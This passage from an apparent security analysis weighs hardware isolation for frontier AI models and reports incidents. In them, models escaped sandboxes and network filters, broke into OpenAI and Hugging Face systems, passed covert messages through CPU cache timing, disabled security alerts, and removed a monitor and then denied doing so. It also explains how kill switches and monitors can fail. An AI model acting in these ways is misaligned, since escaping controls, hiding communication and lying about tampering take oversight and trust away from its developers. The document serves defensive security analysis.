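0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent.

But devices from different companies can contain the same chip or software library. If there were also a 1 per cent chance of a flaw common to both, the total would rise to about 1.2 per cent, nearly five times as much. The operator therefore needs to know which components each device contains. The draft requires different manufacturers but does not explicitly require different components.

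The same principle could work for bandwidth caps, since two limiters in series, both set to the same limit, would still enforce it if one failed. The principle is much harder to apply to accelerators, because a model's weights must be readable wherever the computation happens, and a second brand of accelerator would add another place to steal them from.

Supplier controls guard against counterfeit parts and tampering before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues propose that laboratories keep an inventory of suppliers, extend security requirements to subcontractors, and examine critical parts with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Laboratories would also test a sample of new accelerators to confirm that attestation works and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

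Testing a random sample of chips can find a fault that every chip shares, but will probably miss a backdoor present in only a few. If one chip in a thousand contains a backdoor, a sample of 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Even then, the test might miss the backdoor, which could stay inactive until it received a secret signal. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacture can bypass all its other security mechanisms. They therefore ask chip makers to protect design and production as well.

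The manufacturer's signing key is another shared point of failure. Under the draft, accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A state that stole this key, or forced the manufacturer to use it, could produce malicious firmware that every accelerator of that type would accept. Attestation would reveal an unfamiliar version unless the malicious code ran early enough to falsify the report. Requiring a second signature from the laboratory would help, but the chip would have to support it.

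#### Proofs of correctness

Formal verification addresses programming errors in the supervisor. According to Mickens and colleagues, projects such as seL4 and mC2 have shown that a proof can rule out buffer overflows, memory leaks and functions that never finish. A buffer overflow resembles the error that let GPUBreach take over the host, so a proof of this kind could prevent similar attacks.

A proof covers only the system and requirements it describes. It normally assumes that the processor follows its specification and that memory keeps its contents. Rowhammer and Battering RAM both violate the assumption about memory. BreakFAST depended on an interaction between the security processor and the chip's internal network. A proof of the firmware alone would probably have missed it, because the firmware's memory operations were legitimate and the hypervisor had changed where they went. Verifying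 a security core would therefore require modeling the hardware around it.

In 2025, Mickens and colleagues described verified software as notoriously labour-intensive to produce. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs could reduce that labour, but people would still have to decide whether the specification describes the right system.

#### Open designs

Open designs address flaws that survive because few outsiders can look for them. Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer AMD's security processor because AMD had published nothing about how it protects the root seed. Some evidence suggests that outside review helps. Before the first release of the system that Shen and Qin attacked, a joint review by AMD and Google found multiple vulnerabilities in the security processor's firmware. AMD published part of the firmware in 2023, and another researcher then found several more errors, including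 typing mistakes and missing input checks. But the weak protection of Milan's fuses remained undiscovered because it was in hardware that AMD had not made public.

OpenTitan and Caliptra extend this openness to the hardware. OpenTitan is an open design for a root-of-trust chip, which stores keys and checks the first firmware to run. Caliptra is a similar block that manufacturers can build into larger chips, such as processors and accelerators. Outsiders can examine both designs before anyone manufactures them, while a mistake in the boot ROM is still easy to correct. Neither would stop an attack on the main memory bus, because other components encrypt the memory.

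An open design also doesn't prove that a delivered chip matches it. Software users can compile published code and compare the result with the program they received, but there is no equally simple check for chips. Specialists could remove a chip's layers and photograph its circuits, but this destroys the chip, so they can check only a sample.

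## The case for isolation and the objections to it

The case for isolating AI models in hardware rests on five premises:

1. Frontier models are valuable enough for a state to attack, or may themselves probe the systems around them.
2. Shared hardware has flaws that software cannot fully repair.
3. Some of these flaws surface only after operators have installed the hardware.
4. Separating the hardware removes a whole class of flaws at once.
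5. The cost is bearable.

The case for private memory and separate machines depends on all five premises. The case for a gateway depends on fewer, because a gateway limits what leaves a cluster regardless of which flaw the attacker used to get in. An objection can therefore weaken the case for one defence without affecting the case for another.

### Premise 1: states or the models themselves will attack

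In an early post on infrastructure for AI, OpenAI wrote that sophisticated attackers with strategic aims pursue the technology, and that the company defends against them every day. This general statement is weak evidence that any state has made the billion-dollar effort that the SL5 draft assumes. A state also has cheaper options. It can train its own model on the answers of a public one, recruit a researcher, or wait, since stolen weights lose value as newer models appear. But it can't train on the answers of a model that a laboratory keeps to itself, which may be the model most worth stealing.

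The premise holds if either of its two halves is true, and the evidence that models may probe their surroundings grew much stronger in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They also broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

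On 20 September, another OpenAI model reached the internet during a routine training task, which may be a better guide to how models behave in ordinary work than a test of hacking skills. The task was to find information about a person from clues in a blog post. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the search tool had returned irrelevant results, so the model found a gap in the network filter and sent its questions to a public chatbot.

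The problem affects more than one company. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI about 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope of a hacking exercise, although the instructions named several systems as off limits. Two of the events involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved models from another laboratory.

The models in these incidents used easier routes through networks and software, and none of them used Rowhammer. The incidents therefore support the premise, but they don't show that a model would attack memory chips.

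### How OpenAI responded

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The incident was one of the reasons, and another was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the top category of hacking ability in its safety framework.

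The company put model-written code in stronger sandboxes, which are confined environments for running untrusted programs. It did the same with software that an attacker could compromise through the model output it processes. It also added network controls meant to ensure that breaking into one job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

The September lapse came a month later. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company calling the lapse "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

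On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the system that resulted. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes it in detail. Frontier models now train without live internet access, inside three barriers:

- a sandbox that restricts what the model may do;
- a virtual machine that separates its work from the computer underneath;
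- a network and cloud boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

The models practise browsing on stored copies of web pages.

#### The 35-second halt

OpenAI can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene, using a system introduced in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026) explains the mechanism in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job gets an identification number, which it must include in every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system marks its number as terminated through Control Room, and the engine then rejects further requests. This can take up to 35 seconds because the engine stores recent approvals to avoid checking every request afresh. If Control Room fails, the engine rejects all requests.

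Guillotine's heartbeat also shuts the model off when the supervisor disappears. But Control Room works through the inference software and has no separate wires to the processors. An attacker who controlled that software could presumably ignore the order to stop.

A faster halt would have shortened the September incident only if someone had ordered it sooner. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that staff received a top-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and that a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. But the model kept working for almost two and a half hours. Under rules OpenAI published in August, staff should have paused the job if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

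A bandwidth cap limits the damage during a delay like this. If a model had access to a trillion one-byte weights, it could copy all of them within two and a half hours over a 1 Gbit/s connection. Over the 1.7 Mbit/s link in the earlier examples, it could send about 1.9 gigabytes in that time, or 0.2 per cent of the total.

#### Which defences the incidents support

Network and software boundaries failed in the July and September incidents. The models did not need to corrupt a supervisor's memory, so private memory would not have stopped them. The incidents support the case for hardware gateways much more directly than the case for private memory, although a gateway that permits the wrong connection can fail in the same way. GitLab (2026) points out that if an AI workload takes over a service on a list of approved destinations, it can reach everything that service can reach.

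OpenAI's later tests support this point. After July, the company kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's test agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, each giving limited internet access. An operator could send metrics and logs over a one-way link because they only need to travel outwards, but authentication needs replies, so it would have to run inside the boundary. Alspach reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that some security experts think tests of models with the strongest hacking abilities may even need an air gap.

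Two smaller incidents in early October are more relevant to security cores. According to Clubic, one OpenAI agent turned off alerts to the security team during a programming task, and another removed its own monitoring module and then denied it. OpenAI concluded that both agents had taken ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards.

Agents could not access a monitor in private memory while it was running. But if they could edit the monitor's source code, the next version would load with their changes. A security core would have prevented these incidents only if people had to approve every change to its software.

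### Premise 2: software cannot fully repair shared hardware

Rowhammer on GPUs is the most dramatic evidence for this premise, but no one has made it work on HBM, the memory that large clusters mostly use. Although the few tests so far don't rule it out, an operator whose GPUs all use HBM has good reason to prioritize other risks.

But programs on the same server still share its CPU caches and ordinary memory. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described tests in which the company's own models attacked the environments where it trains and evaluates frontier models. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the results. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors, but they escaped from virtual machines and found a way to pass messages between agents by changing data in a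 processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

OpenAI reported and fixed flaws in several virtual machines. It responded to the cache messages by adding checks for models trying to collaborate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. These checks may catch the messages, but they do not remove the shared cache that carries them. These findings are fairly direct evidence for the premise from inside a leading laboratory, though the agents had been instructed to look for weaknesses.

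Partial repairs may be good enough for many operators. Siloz's separate memory regions and Quarantine's separate cores, for example, block many known attacks on existing servers. A criminal who met these defences would probably try something easier, but a state with years to work on an attack might persist. The remaining flaws therefore matter mainly to operators who expect such an attacker.

Google paid only $600 for the GPUBreach report, which could suggest that it saw little danger to its own cloud. Reward programmes generally base payments on a flaw's effect on the company's own products, and this attack depended on NVIDIA's driver and on particular memory chips. If Google rarely lets unrelated customers share the affected cards, a small reward makes sense, but it would be poor evidence about the danger to a cloud company that does let them share.

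### Premise 3: flaws surface after deployment

For example, NVIDIA advised customers in 2025 to turn on ECC to protect their GPUs against Rowhammer. A year later, buyers who had relied on that advice learned that GPUThor could bypass ECC, and a driver update could not fully fix the cards they already owned.

Suppose that each year there is a 20 per cent chance of someone discovering a serious, unrepairable flaw in a particular chip. An operator who keeps the chip for four years then has a

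1 − 0.8⁴ = 59 per cent

chance of being affected. The 20 per cent is only an illustration. The known cases probably make the true rate look higher than it is, because researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works than one that fails.

AI may also help find flaws earlier. OpenAI's test agents found previously unknown software flaws, and chip makers could run similar searches on a design before manufacturing it, which would benefit future chips. Owners of existing chips could be worse off, since attackers can run the same searches and the hardware is already installed.

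Protective hardware also has flaws that surface late. Researchers recovered the root seed from AMD's Milan processors long after customers had installed them, and the core that failed to protect it was there specifically for security. Each security core, encryption device or programmable network card that an operator adds could contain a similar mistake. This risk favours simple forms of separation, such as a slow network link, which has far fewer ways to fail than a security processor with its own operating system and device drivers.

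### Premise 4: separation removes a whole class of flaws

Machines that don't share memory chips, caches or branch predictors cannot interfere with each other through these components. Separation therefore protects against undiscovered flaws in those parts, which patches cannot fix.

Leading laboratories already have much of this protection because they usually run a model on whole machines and seldom share its GPUs with other customers. They would gain little by spending more to keep those customers out.

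A laboratory's machine can have a single customer and still run programs that need to be isolated from each other, because an untrusted program may now come from one of the laboratory's own models. In OpenAI's tests, the agents that exchanged messages through a cache all worked for the same company.

Giving every agent its own machine would be wasteful. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI assigned 10,000 agents to a single mathematical problem. If one server can run 50 agents, they would need 200 shared servers, compared with 10,000 if each agent had its own. Grouping agents by task would be much cheaper. Agents working on the same problem usually have permission to communicate, so a leak between them matters little. The laboratory could put agents with unrelated tasks on different machines, and keep all agents off the machines that store weights or run monitors.

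However carefully the operator divides the processors and memory, shared services such as a software repository or login server can still connect the machines.

### Premise 5: the cost is bearable

This is the hardest premise to assess, because the burden depends on how much isolation the operator chooses. Giving each model its own machine is already common practice, but air-gapping a laboratory would change how everyone in it works.

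#### Slower research

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The two-week pause and the later one from 20 September to 1 October add up to about 25 days, or 7 per cent of a year, though they affected different work. Much of the disruption came from changing a running system in a hurry. A laboratory that built the barriers before it needed them would probably lose less time.

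Monitoring requires additional compute every day. OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, so monitoring 10,000 GPUs of inference would take about 2,000 more. Isolation does not remove this overhead, because OpenAI's September safety case relied on monitoring to catch anything that got past the network restrictions.

Research environments are also hard to confine because they keep changing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an OpenAI security engineer who explained that thousands of researchers build, alter and test these environments, and that training needs many different tools and resources. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in practice mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He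 also doubted that the security gain would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

OpenAI avoided this by isolating only the models. Its researchers still run their experiments remotely, according to Clubic. This is much cheaper than the air gap Adler had in mind, but it protects against less, since an intruder who steals a researcher's login may still be able to get in from outside. The SL5 draft offers a compromise in which researchers work from secured rooms in other cities over encrypted links. They would not have to work in Iowa, but the company would have to build the rooms and vet the staff.

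A company that takes these precautions may fall behind one that does not. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its pause as harmful to its competitive position and wants common standards so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage. Such standards would spread the expense of isolation across companies without reducing it.

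#### Easier ways to steal a model

Staff, suppliers and ordinary software probably give thieves easier routes than shared memory does. Attackers have already exploited a flaw in server management controllers, but no one has reported a GPU Rowhammer attack outside a laboratory. Similarly, The Stack reports that an OpenAI engineer had warned on 1 July about models attacking the operating system's kernel to escape a sandbox, but that "a more traditional culprit" caused the July incident.

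A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the theft of a model would cost a laboratory $10 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $500 million a year. If 2 per cent of thefts would use shared hardware, closing that route is worth at most

$500 million × 0.02 = $10 million a year.

If 80 per cent would send the weights out over the network, and a gateway would stop half of those, the gateway is worth

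$500 million × 0.8 × 0.5 = $200 million a year.

All these figures are invented, but the gateway's 20-to-1 advantage depends only on the shares and on how well each defence works, not on the value of the model.

The calculation assumes that a thief who fails on one route gives up, but a state would try another. As the laboratory improves its passwords, staff vetting and network controls, shared hardware becomes relatively more attractive to an attacker skilled enough to exploit it. The objection is therefore a good reason to fix ordinary weaknesses first, but a much weaker reason to ignore hardware once they are fixed.

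#### Confidential computing as an alternative

Confidential computing, which hides a workload from its host, could let an operator protect a model on shared or rented machines without rebuilding the data centre. The tests on Huawei's accelerator suggest that it need not slow the model much. For a company that rents its servers and cannot control the building, it may be the only affordable protection.

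It is a poor substitute in two other situations. The first is when the customer distrusts the cloud company's technicians, who could use the cheap attacks on the memory bus. The second is when the danger comes from the model itself, because hiding a workload does not confine it and prevents a supervisor on the host from inspecting it.

A laboratory with its own guarded building might sensibly use both dedicated machines, which would keep other programs away from the model, and encryption, which would make it harder for an administrator to copy the weights.

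### Three operators

The argument leads to different purchases for a cloud company, a laboratory with a public chatbot and a laboratory whose models do its research.

| Operator | Security core with private memory | Hardware gateway | Physical isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud renting out shared GPUs | Strong case, since one breach of the supervisor exposes many customers | Good for enforcing network rules, but a low cap would block normal use | Strong case for separate machines, none for an air gap |
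| Laboratory serving a public model | Modest case | Strong case, with a guard as well as a cap | Whole machines are already common; code that the model runs needs its own |
| Laboratory automating its research | Strong case in principle, but no suitable product | Strongest case, because the cap can be low | Strong case for separate machines and a separate network |

The cloud company is the only one of the three whose business is running strangers' programs side by side, so the Rowhammer results apply to it most directly. Giving each customer a whole GPU would protect customers' data on the card but not the host. The GPUThor attacker was the card's only user and still took over the host. On a server with eight such GPUs and eight customers, one hostile customer might therefore reach the other seven.

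Renting out whole servers would prevent this, but a customer who needs one GPU would have to pay for eight. For small jobs, the company could use GPUs on which no one has produced bit flips, keep ECC and the IOMMU on, and stop customers from changing either setting. A network card that enforces the traffic rules would limit what an attacker could do after taking over a host. The company cannot impose a very low bandwidth cap, because many customers have good reasons to move large files.

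**The laboratory with a public model** is at more risk from stolen passwords, dishonest staff and flaws in management software than from neighbouring workloads accessing its memory. A gateway helps against all of these when the thief has to send the weights out over the network. Its cap on outgoing data can't be very tight, though, because a popular chatbot's answers need enough bandwidth for a thief to copy the weights within hours. The laboratory therefore also needs a guard that checks whether outgoing messages are genuine answers.

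Many public models now run code for their users. The laboratory should run that code on machines that hold no weights, because both the user and the model may be hostile. For copies of the model in rented data centres, confidential computing is a reasonable addition, provided the laboratory trusts the people who can open the servers.

A laboratory that automates its research has the strongest case for strict isolation. Its models write and run large amounts of code that nobody reads, and its unreleased weights may be its most valuable ones. The results that need to leave the weight enclave can also be small, so a cap on outgoing data can delay theft of the weights for months.

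Developers are most tempted to relax isolation when their own employees use the model. OpenAI applies its strictest isolation while a model is in training and testing. Once employees start using the model for their work, 日本時事新聞 reports, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and from then on relies more on the model's training, automatic filters and monitoring. A model that helps with research needs much of this access, but it gets the access at the stage when it could do the most damage inside the company.

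The SL5 draft would instead keep researchers and models together on a network with no outside connection. A laboratory could bring in copies of web pages and software through a one-way link and still let its models work on internal code. But it would lose live web access and any work that involves outside services.

The laboratory would also want a security core to protect its monitors from the models, but no one appears to sell one that can supervise a GPU. In the meantime, it could run the monitors on separate servers and deny its agents permission to change the monitors' code. These measures need no new chips and would have blocked the kind of editing that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October.
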